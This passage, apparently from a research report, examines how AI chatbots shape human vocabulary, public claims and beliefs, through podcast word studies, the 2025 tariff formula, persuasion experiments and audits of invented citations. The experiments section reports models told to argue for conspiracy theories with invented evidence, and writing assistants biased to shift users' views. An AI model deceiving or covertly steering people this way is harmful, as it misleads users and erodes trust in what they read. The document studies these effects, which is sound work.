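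The researchers compared "delve" with words such as "arc" and "dose". They excluded the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning, because a speaker who switches from "explore" to "delve" makes "explore" rarer, which would exaggerate the gap between "delve" and the comparison words. They also excluded words that GPT models strongly favour or avoid. From the rest, they chose the 100 whose past frequencies had moved most like that of "delve".

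The method assumes that ChatGPT hasn't affected the donor words, which the researchers say they can't guarantee. It also assumes that words whose use moved together for six years would have continued to do so without ChatGPT. Nothing obvious connects "arc" with "delve", so it matters a great deal how often such a match fails for other reasons. The researchers checked this with a placebo test that treated each of the 100 donors in turn as the word supposedly affected by ChatGPT. If many of them had drifted as far from their synthetic versions as "delve" did, the result for "delve" would be weak evidence of ChatGPT's influence.

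### Results from the podcasts

In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44% above its counterfactual between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. None of the 100 placebos drifted as far, which gives a placebo p-value of 0.010 (1 in 101), the lowest possible with that many placebos. The gap was smaller in other kinds of podcast. The table also gives the gap for the latest six months of data, November 2025 to April 2026.

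| Podcasts | Months 13–18 (95% interval) | p | Latest six months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | 0.010 | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | 0.059 | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | 0.040 | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample across all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | 0.218 | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | 0.663 | −38% (−68 to +13) |

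The rise is therefore clear in science and technology, but uncertain or absent in other categories. Removing the ten shows that used "delve" most left that increase almost unchanged, so it did not come from just a few shows.

"Delve" is also the word that first made people suspicious, so a test of many words is more convincing. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their synthetic versions, 13 of them by clearly more than noise would explain. The other eight fell, two of them clearly. After 18 months, the extra growth averaged about 11% for the 36 words, compared with about 1% for the whole vocabulary. That average is much smaller than the rise in "delve".

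The timing supports ChatGPT as the cause. When the researchers treated each of 28 earlier dates as the release date, the favoured words showed almost no change in growth. Selecting words by their GPT score also guards against the common mistake of attributing changes in what people talk about to ChatGPT. "GPU" and "Python" became more common in the same period because people were talking more about machine learning, and "pandemic" became rarer. GPT models have no strong preference for the two technical words, but a search for every word whose frequency changed would have included all three.

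Still, the researchers don't know whether any particular speaker had ever used ChatGPT. A podcast guest may have picked up "delve" from a colleague or from a paper that ChatGPT had edited. Such indirect exposure would count towards the effect of ChatGPT's release, but the researchers couldn't trace it back to a conversation with the model.

### An experiment with cups and mugs

Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary. In each round of a guessing game, participants questioned a chatbot based on GPT-4o to work out which of six pictures it had been given. Unknown to them, the researchers had instructed it to use only one word, chosen at random, from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix". After each round, participants described the picture aloud.

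Participants used a given word 61% of the time when the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time when the chatbot had used the alternative. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and the figures were 58% and 23%. In the last task, they had to choose between the two words for a picture and picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

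Only 15 participants (3%) noticed anything about the model's choice of words. Like the shoppers who denied that position affected their choice of stockings, most participants could not have told a verifier what had influenced them.

Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence in the study, but only for an effect over minutes. The researchers take the result as a sign that the words had become entrenched. A simpler explanation is that recently heard words come to mind more easily, and only a test days or weeks later could separate the two. The participants also already knew these everyday words, so "mug" is a poor stand-in for a rare, bookish verb like "delve". They also didn't need to be persuaded of anything to switch words, since saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't express a different belief.

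### A podcast study without a counterfactual

Anderson and colleagues also studied unscripted podcasts, on a much smaller scale. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology shows, half from before 2022 and half from after it, totaling 22.1 million words. Of 34 words associated with AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. Use of these 20 words rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while use of synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" barely changed. Fourteen of the words became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common, two of them significantly.

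Anderson and colleagues call this a moderate convergence between human and AI word choice, and they decline to say that AI caused it. They have no counterfactual, and many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. People may have been adopting these words anyway, as they adopted "touch base" in the 2000s, and models may have amplified the trend. They argue that researchers would have to follow individual speakers for years, and record how much AI language each one hears or reads, to show more than convergence.

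The two studies found similar increases in the use of "delve". Anderson and colleagues report a 47% rise, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, and Yakura and colleagues' comparable before-and-after figure is about 50%. The rise in Anderson and colleagues' study was not significant. Their smaller corpus contains only about 31 uses of the word before 2022 and 50 after, too few to rule out chance. Lex Fridman's podcast also supplied 21% of the corpus's words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so his guests' habits could affect the averages. In Yakura and colleagues' corpus, the largest show made up less than 0.5% of episodes.

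The two studies' results conflict for other words. "Crucial" fell by a quarter in Anderson and colleagues' recordings, but in the larger study it was among the words that rose most clearly above their synthetic versions. The smaller study runs into 2025, while the larger one measures growth only to May 2024, which may account for some of the difference.

Yakura and colleagues' results address much of the concern about earlier trends, because a synthetic control accounts for steady growth from before the release. The method could still miss a word whose use was about to rise sharply anyway, since new expressions often spread slowly and then quickly. But many of the words that GPT models prefer would have had to rise this way at about the same time, just after ChatGPT appeared and not on any of the 28 earlier dates. ChatGPT's release is the better explanation for the rise among people who talk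 about science and technology on podcasts. Anderson and colleagues' caution is justified for the general population and for any individual speaker.

### The fall of "delve"

In the podcasts, "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then declined. Its use in writing had already begun to fall. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. "Delve", "intricate" and several other words became rarer from April 2024, within weeks of widely read papers naming them as signs of ChatGPT.

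Geng and Trotta conclude that authors began to avoid the words. Other researchers had attributed the drop in usage to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, but a drop caused by that model should have come later. Geng and Trotta also point out that "significant", another word ChatGPT uses especially often, continued to rise. It is too common to arouse suspicion, and the paper that had flagged it drew less attention.

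The models also changed. Yakura and colleagues found that editing by GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds of "delve" in scientific abstracts by about 380. The figure was about 100 for GPT-4-turbo, about 40 for GPT-4o, and about 0.7 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 made the word rarer. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, considers both explanations and concludes that the 2024 peak was an artefact of a single generation of models.

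Both explanations are probably partly right, as the timing suggests that people avoided the word at first, and newer models could then have kept it rare. Speech might help to separate the two explanations. If people only heard "delve" less often from chatbots, we would expect its use to drift back towards the baseline. A fall well below the baseline would suggest that they were avoiding it, although GPT-5's rare use of the word might contribute. The latest podcast figures are all below the baseline, but the interval excludes zero only in the sample across all categories, where "delve" had never clearly risen. The synthetic controls are also based on data that end in November 2022, so the April 2026 baseline is extrapolated more than three years ahead.

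Neither explanation involves a change in what anyone believes. If newer models dropped the word, their users may be reading and believing as many answers as before. If speakers avoid the word, they have learned what AI prose sounds like, and people who consult a chatbot about everything may have the most reason to hide that they do. A verifier who tracked only "delve" could wrongly conclude that the influence of AI had collapsed after 2024. The same verifier would have found no sign of influence on Stack Exchange, because use of the words on Liu's list rose there but use of "delve" did not.

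Geng and Trotta recommend following common words instead, including those that models use less than people do, such as "is" and "are". Few writers would think to disguise these. But the shifts in how often people use them are small and show up only across very large collections of text, so they are of little use for a single speech or document.

### From words to beliefs

Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential associations and ways of thinking might pass from models to people the same way words do. Anderson and colleagues similarly worry that political and social beliefs could "seep in" through repeated exposure. Neither study measured beliefs, and beliefs may be harder to shift than vocabulary. A person can start saying "mug" without effort and without contradicting anything they already think, but an official who accepts a chatbot's forecast may have to give up an opinion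 and defend the new one in public.

Some words do show a speaker's position. If she began to call the congestion charge a "tax on drivers", her listeners would reasonably suspect that she had turned against it. "Delve" doesn't show a position. She could say that she had delved into the diversion figures and still reject the forecast, or she could accept all of it and explain it in language she has used for twenty years. To learn whether she believes the forecast, a verifier has to look for its claim in what she says.

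## Claims that people repeat in public

A claim commits the speaker to something being true, which a word such as "delve" does not. If a transport official's speech contains the same forecast as a chatbot's answer, with the same reason for it, the two appear to match in content. A verifier then has to check that they make the same claim, and estimate how often people would make it without the chatbot's influence.

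### Matching a statement to an output

People rarely repeat an AI's answer word for word, so a verifier has to match by meaning. The verifier breaks the answer and the public statement into single claims, pairs the claims that mean the same thing and compares their dates. The verifier also needs to know whether the speaker agrees with the claim, because people sometimes repeat a claim to rebut it.

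Language models can do much of this work. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people write social media posts about a conspiracy theory before and after discussing it with a chatbot. One model extracted the specific factual claims from each of the chatbot's messages. Five models from different developers then rated every post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers used the median rating. When one of the researchers rated 150 posts by hand, the models and the human agreed on which side a post took 87% of the time, and their scores differed by 11 points on average. The method can usually identify a post's side, but it is too coarse to detect a small change in one person's position.

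With those models, the theory that each post discussed was known in advance. A verifier who searches millions of stored answers for one that resembles an official's speech will nearly always find a match, because chatbots have discussed most common opinions. It is safer to start from the answers that the official probably received.

Distinctive details matter most when judging whether a public claim reflects an AI's influence. If residents' groups say that every congestion charge will divert traffic, a match on a forecast of 4,300 extra cars a day on one named street is much stronger evidence than a match on that general objection. A match on a planted falsehood would be stronger still.

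### The 2025 tariff formula

The best-known attempt to trace a government policy to a chatbot relied on a match of this kind. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs with a placard that listed the "tariffs charged to the USA" by each country and a "discounted reciprocal tariff" at half that rate, according to Treasury & Risk's *This is the formula Trump's team used to calculate tariffs* (2025).

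The writer James Surowiecki worked out that each number in the first set of figures was the US trade deficit with a country divided by US imports from it, not a tariff. Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* gives Cambodia as an example. In 2024 the United States sold Cambodia $321.6 million of goods and bought $12.7 billion. The deficit was therefore about 97% of imports, which matches the figure on the placard.

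The White House objected to Surowiecki's account and published its own formula, according to Dawn, which was summarising a report in The Verge. Written so that a deficit gives a positive rate, the formula is:

rate = (m − x) / (ε × φ × m)

Here m is US imports from the country, x is US exports to it, ε is the responsiveness of import demand to prices, and φ is the share of a tariff that is passed on to prices. Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out that the government had set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. These multiply to 1, so the formula reduces to the one Surowiecki had found.

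The government gave an economic rationale for the tariff rates. In *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, the Office of the United States Trade Representative described them as the rates needed to balance trade with each partner, on the assumption that persistent deficits come from tariffs and other barriers. The office called calculating the effect of every foreign tariff, tax and regulation separately "complex, if not impossible". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the formula on television and cited the Council of Economic Advisers. The objection reported in Dawn was to Surowiecki's arithmetic and did not address whether anybody had consulted a chatbot.

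Users of the social network X asked four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) how the US could easily fix its trade deficits and compete on equal terms. All four gave a version of the deficit formula "with remarkable consistency", according to The Verge, as quoted in Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why* (2025). Fortune called AI use by the White House "the best guess so far", and Computing made a stronger claim in its headline.

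These tests showed that chatbots would propose the formula when asked in a certain way, but not that an official had asked. The wording of the question also accounted for much of the result, since it named trade deficits as the problem and called for an easy solution. In one prompt, which af78 copied into a forum comment, the user told ChatGPT to set a minimum of 10%, a figure already in the announced policy. That part of the match came from the user, so it is a case of reverse flow. The published tests also came after the announcement, when any chatbot that could search the web might have been repeating news coverage.

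The same match could come from a common source. Economists and politicians had written about trade deficits for decades before the models or the policy existed, and the chatbots' answers and the officials' formula could both have come from that writing. Officials and chatbots could also have reached the formula independently, because it follows almost directly from the stated goal. To balance trade with Cambodia by cutting imports alone, the United States would have to reduce them by 97%. Setting ε × φ to 1 means assuming that each percentage point of tariff cuts imports by 1%, so the tariff has to be 97%.

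The match is strong evidence of chatbot use only if officials working without a chatbot would rarely have chosen this formula. Suppose that officials who consulted one would have chosen it 90% of the time. If officials working without one would have chosen it 60% of the time, the match is only 1.5 times as probable with a chatbot as without, and is nearly worthless as evidence. If they would have chosen it 1% of the time, the match is 90 times as probable with a chatbot, and the evidence is strong. Asking four chatbots the same question can support the 90% figure, but it doesn't show whether the figure for officials without a chatbot is closer to 60% or 1%.

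A match on a more distinctive detail would be stronger evidence of influence. A conservative think tank argued that the government had used the wrong value for one variable in its tariff formula, according to Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula was rigged to get inflated rates* (2025). If chatbots had given the same value unprompted before 2 April, common reasoning would be a less plausible explanation for the match. But the chatbot answers that people posted matched the policy on the simple ratio, which is the easiest part to reach independently. A dated draft or a stored conversation would be better evidence than any number of further tests.

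Even a stored conversation would not establish belief, because an official who needed a rate for every country by Wednesday could have accepted the formula without thinking it was good economics. The chatbots' answers also included warnings, which anyone who took the formula from such an answer left out. According to TMZ's *Theories Swirl White House Used A.I. to Calculate Newest Tariffs* (2025), ChatGPT's answer noted that the approach ignored retaliation and supply chains, and Grok's mentioned higher costs for American consumers.

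### Public posts and private beliefs

To find out how well repetition tracks belief, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Costello and colleagues did this in the last of their four experiments, with 1,272 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about, and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance then decided which of four models they talked to, and whether it argued that the theory was true, which the researchers call "bunking", or that it was false, which is debunking. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. (Everyone later had a second conversation in which a chatbot corrected the false claims.)

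Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock post for a public platform and rated how likely they would be to share it, but nobody published the posts. The researchers counted a participant as willing to spread the theory if the post supported it and the participant rated their likelihood of sharing above 50.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it tried | Change in average belief (points) | Change in share willing to post in favour (percentage points) |
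|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | +8.8 (p = .057) |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | +8.5 (p = .061) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | +4.1 (p = .66) |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | −20.8 (p < .001) |

Claude, Grok and Gemini made people believe the theories considerably more, but the increases in posting were small enough that they could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories despite its instructions, and both belief and posting fell.

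The two right-hand columns use different units, so 23.2 and 8.8 can't be compared directly. Someone whose likelihood of sharing rises from 10 to 45 still doesn't count as willing to post. The comparison with debunking is more informative. Claude's debunking moved belief by 17.1 points, somewhat less than its bunking did. Yet across the four models, debunking reduced the share willing to post in favour of a theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against one by 22.2. The researchers got similar results from a continuous measure that multiplied each post's stance by the likelihood of sharing it.

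Changes in belief and changes in sharing were correlated, at .41 after bunking and .34 after debunking. Squaring these figures shows that one accounts for about 17% and 12% of the variation in the other. Some of the unexplained variation must be measurement error, since the study compares a single slider rating with a single short post. But error alone can't easily explain why, among participants whose belief had not moved towards the AI's position at all, debunking still shifted sharing 9.7 points more than bunking did (95% interval 5.3 to 14.2).

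A verifier who counted posts would therefore miss some changes in belief and infer others that had not happened. After bunking, many people believed the theory more but would have said little about it in public. After debunking, some became less willing to spread a theory they believed as much as before. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The starting figures are also consistent with a loose connection between belief and willingness to post. At least 23.9% of people must have been willing to post in favour at the outset, since that share later fell by 23.9 points, yet nobody had rated their belief above 75.

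People may behave differently with a real audience. Costello and colleagues cite research in which stated intentions to share predicted actual sharing fairly well, but they measured their own participants' intentions minutes after the conversation. A public official also has far more to lose than an anonymous survey participant. Their sample excluded committed believers, who may be less cautious.

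### Writing with a biased assistant

People now write many public statements with an AI assistant that suggests the next sentence. Its suggestions affect the statement directly, but the writer's belief may change less, or later.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured what people wrote separately from what they believed. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set to argue one side. Independent judges labelled the opinion in each sentence, and the writers later answered a survey about their own views.

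People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Attitudes changed less. In the survey, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35% of the control group. The text shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations and attitudes by about 0.2. This comparison is rough because the two scales differ, but anyone who read only the posts would have overestimated how much the writers' opinions had changed.

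Part of the excess came from convenience. The opinions in the posts shifted most among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and about half as much among those who took four to six minutes. But few participants simply let the model write. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought earlier, and the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Like the students who misremembered their views on busing, some participants apparently remembered their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones.

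*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments by most of the same team. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured testing ended up almost half a point closer to its view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

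In the second experiment, the researchers avoided relying on unreliable recollections by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's stayed the same.

About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions, yet their attitudes shifted too. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so a group that accepts none probably contains more opponents than average. That would make a shift harder to find, so finding one is more convincing. A verifier therefore can't rule out an assistant's influence on a writer just because the text contains no pasted phrases.

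Telling participants that the assistant was biased, whether beforehand or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their views. Lack of awareness therefore can't fully explain the shift, although it was common. Roughly three-quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

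Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the suggestions led people to write in more biased ways, and that older psychological research shows that what people write can change what they think. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they wrote, infer their opinion from it, or find that arguments for one side come to mind more easily. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. All three would help explain why warnings failed, because a warning makes people distrust the assistant, but by then the arguments are in their own sentences or memory. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better.

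If writing can change belief, people may also write a claim first and come to believe it later. Suppose the transport official lets an assistant finish a paragraph against the congestion charge because the briefing is due. She has accepted the claim but does not yet believe it. A survey the next day might find that she does, and the briefing would then be a cause of her belief as well as a trace of it. Neither *Science Advances* experiment followed participants for weeks afterwards, so it is unclear how long such a belief would last.

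### Claims that spread between people

Once the official has made the claim, her colleagues may repeat it. These repetitions may not be evidence of the chatbot's indirect influence, because people already tend to resemble their friends and colleagues, a tendency that sociologists call homophily. Her colleagues might have made the same claim without hearing it from her.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the difficulty of detecting influence with a parent's question: "If your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Suppose Joey jumps and his friend Ian does too. Ian might have been inspired by Joey's example. They might also have become friends because they both love jumping off bridges, or roller coasters, or they might both have been standing on a bridge that was collapsing. Stopping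 Joey would tend to stop Ian only in the first case.

The general argument has three steps. Suppose a colleague repeats the official's claim a week after she makes it.

- What the official said last week carries information about her lasting traits, such as a dislike of road charges.
- Because the two are close, her traits carry information about her colleague's.
- The colleague's traits help to determine what he says this week.

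Her statement therefore predicts his even if he never heard it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when nobody has recorded the relevant traits, observational data cannot distinguish this correlation from influence without strong assumptions. More data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does adjusting for what he said earlier.

Some researchers had hoped to solve the problem by looking at one-sided friendships. If the colleague counts the official as a friend but she doesn't count him as one, she should influence him more than he influences her, whereas similarity alone should look the same in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this by simulating networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend still appeared to have more influence than the person who named them, when a fair test would have shown this about half the time. This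 happened because people in the simulation tended to name friends with more typical traits, and those traits affected behaviour over time.

Another of their simulations is relevant to comparisons between people who use chatbots and people who don't. Each simulated person belonged to one of two social types and mostly knew others of the same type. Their initial opinions were assigned by coin flips, and they then repeatedly copied the opinion of a random acquaintance. Opinion soon became correlated with type, although type had no effect on opinion, and in one run the correlation later changed sign. If chatbot users mostly know other chatbot users, they could come to share an opinion in the same way without getting it from a chatbot.

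*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains a further problem, which is that people with social ties also tend to be exposed to the same things. The official's colleagues may read the same consultant's report or ask the same chatbot the same question. If they asked the chatbot, it did influence them, but a map of who repeated whom would show the official as the source.

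More detailed data reduces the problem but does not remove it. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study in which Aral and colleagues matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics before estimating how an online service had spread between them. An unrecorded trait could still explain part of what looked like contagion. Shalizi and Thomas also propose splitting a network into random halves many times and testing whether one half's past behaviour predicts the other's, but they warn that the test may be too weak to be practical.

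### Measuring reach

Investigators of covert propaganda have mostly measured how far claims spread rather than whether people believe them. Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network analysis company Graphika, proposed a six-category scale for this in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020). It uses only evidence that outside researchers can observe as soon as the posts appear.

A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation reaches one community on each of several platforms, or several communities on one platform. Higher categories depend on whether the claim spreads more widely, gets into the mainstream media, is amplified by influential people, or provokes a policy response or a call to violence. OpenAI has used the scale in its reports on influence operations that used its models.

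The Breakout Scale appeals to developers because they can see what an account generated and search for the same text elsewhere, but cannot survey the people who read it. The scale gives analysts a measure of impact "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted", according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. It doesn't measure changes in belief either. Journalists who expose a false story and politicians who denounce it can raise an operation's category without believing the story. The tariff formula, for example, spread widely on X through people ridiculing it.

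A low category is equally hard to interpret. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has proved limited for others. An operation that used a chatbot to persuade one official in private would not spread through any community, so an analyst would have nothing to rate unless the official repeated the claim or acted on it.

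## Citations and invented details

The tariff formula matched the chatbots' answers, but officials could have reached it without a chatbot. Details that a chatbot has invented are better evidence, because officials and the chatbot can't both have taken them from another source. Suppose the transport official's briefing cites a 2021 study of diverted traffic, with a title and three authors, and no such study exists. If a chatbot gave her that reference last month, she can't have found it in the literature, and she is very unlikely to have invented the same title and authors herself.

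A distinctive invented detail works as a tracer because its reappearance identifies where it came from. Publishers of maps and dictionaries have long added fictitious streets and words to catch rivals who copy their work. But a rival may copy a fictitious street without ever considering whether it exists, and people may copy a chatbot's invented details in the same way, so copying a detail doesn't show that someone believes it.

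### How strong each tracer is

Leftover machine markup is the most reliable sign that a model was involved, because hardly anybody would type it by hand. Chatbots mark their sources with internal codes that the interface turns into links, and a user who copies an answer into a document sometimes copies the codes as well. ChatGPT also adds a tag with its own name to many of the web addresses it gives. But a tagged link shows only that someone, perhaps a colleague of the author, got the address from ChatGPT, and the author may still have read the page carefully. Markup is also easy to delete, so its absence is very weak evidence that no model was involved.

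References to works that don't exist are somewhat weaker evidence, because people can also garble a reference or fabricate one on purpose. But models often produce them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of false health information, describes a test in which Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of the 176 references, 35 were to nonexistent works. Another 64 were to real works but had errors in the details. Those errors would make poor tracers, since human authors also get years and page numbers wrong.

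Researchers can also plant a false fact where a model is likely to pick it up. If the fact reappears, it almost certainly came from the planted text, but a person may have read that text directly. A planted fact is therefore the weakest of these tracers for identifying a model's involvement. For a verifier interested in belief, though, it has an advantage over a stray code left in a document, because someone who repeats the fact is making a claim about the world.

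### Counting references that lead nowhere

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the largest search for non-existent references, which covered 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. They took the papers from three preprint servers, which host papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central (PMC), an archive of published biomedical articles.

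Their main difficulty was separating invented works from real ones that an automated search misses. They extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The search allowed for small spelling differences and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were non-academic sources or titles that the software had extracted badly. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove references that were probably not academic, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the titles that were still unmatched.

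Some real works still went unmatched, for instance because the databases did not cover them, so Zhao and colleagues did not treat every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched rate was fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, so they used it as a baseline for ordinary errors and attributed any later excess to language models. The table shows the excess in August 2025.

| Collection | Papers | References (millions) | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
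|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PMC, where the researchers checked one recent paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result.

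The researchers consider the estimate conservative. In the Google Scholar step, they counted a title as real if several papers had consistently cited it, so an invented reference that has spread from paper to paper can pass as real. This supports their view, because the method is most likely to miss the inventions that people copied most.

The evidence that models caused the increase includes its timing and where it occurred. Excess rates were higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts contained more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of these signs. But the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release and well after researchers had started using it to write. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots had by then gained search and research functions, so authors used them to find literature as well as to polish prose. This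 is plausible, but they did not test it.

The increase was also spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. We would expect this pattern if many authors accepted a few of a model's suggestions without looking them up.

Reviewers, editors and moderators missed most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there, although authors, reviewers and editors had all had a chance to notice them before publication. On arXiv, where moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check references, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through moderation.

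None of these figures can show whether a model invented a particular reference. Zhao and colleagues use "hallucinated citations" to mean the excess of unmatched references over the baseline in a whole population of references. Suppose that 1% of references in some collection went unmatched before 2023 and 1.39% do now. The excess is 0.39 percentage points, as on arXiv, but it makes up only 28% of the unmatched references. The other 72% are ordinary errors, and the count can't distinguish them from the invented references. So when Zhao and colleagues compared researchers whose papers were affected with other researchers, they gave each unmatched reference a probability of being invented, based on its date.

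### What share of cases is due to models

The 28% comes from a formula that a verifier can apply to any trace with a known baseline:

share due to models = (observed rate − baseline) / observed rate

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate, for example, what share of lung cancers among smokers is due to smoking.

In a second large audit, *Fabricated citations* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked references that carried an identifying number. They counted a reference as fabricated if the number belonged to a different work and they could not find the title in the major databases. They found such a reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

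The rate rose from 3.5 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 36.1 in early 2026. If 2023 is the baseline, models account for (36.1 − 3.5) / 36.1, or about 90%, of the early 2026 rate.

This assumes that models caused none of the cases in 2023, which is almost certainly wrong, because ChatGPT was available throughout that year. A lower baseline would raise the share above 90%. The calculation also assumes that other causes have not become more common since. Topaz and colleagues name deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that produce and sell fake research papers) as other possible causes. If paper mills have grown, the share due to models is lower. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

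| Assumption about causes other than models | Baseline per 10,000 papers | Share due to models in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused every case in 2023, no growth since | 3.5 | 90% |
| Caused half the cases in 2023, no growth since | 1.8 | 95% |
| Caused every case in 2023, tripled since | 10.6 | 71% |

The other causes could explain the whole increase only if they had grown about tenfold in roughly two and a half years, which is unlikely. It is much more likely that paper mills have started using language models. Their invented references would then be correctly attributed to models, but they wouldn't show whether anyone believed what the models wrote, since a paper mill doesn't care whether its references are real.

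The two audits produced different estimates of how common invented references are. In Zhao and colleagues' four collections, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, so the increase alone amounts to at least one paper in 50. Topaz and colleagues' figure for 2025 is one paper in 458. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only the references with an identifying number, about 97 million of 126 million, and a work that doesn't exist has no number of its own. Their strict criteria probably miss many invented references, but they also exclude most ordinary errors, so a reference that meets them is more likely to come from a model.

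### Checking a single reference

A journalist with one suspicious briefing can't rely on a rate and has to check each reference. Software is of limited help. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references they had verified by hand, 33 of which had problems ranging from a wrong title to a work that nobody could find. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the 33 faulty ones. The test was small, and almost a third of its references were faulty. The proportion is far lower in ordinary papers, so most of the references these tools flag there would be sound.

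Even if a manual search confirms that a cited work doesn't exist, the author may not have got the reference from a model. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication but appear in the reference lists of other papers. As authors copy these references from one another, more of the appearances share a common source, so the earliest appearance of an invented reference is better evidence of a model's involvement than later ones.

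Real references suggested by a model probably far outnumber invented ones, but they leave no trace of their origin. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for indirect signs. When an invented reference named real researchers, they had on average published 68.8% more papers than the researchers named in comparable real references. Papers containing invented references also had real references to more productive and widely cited researchers than papers from the same field and month with reference lists of the same length. This suggests that models affect which real work gets cited. But authors who don't check their references may also tend to cite famous names anyway, so the evidence is only suggestive, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

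### The invented eye condition

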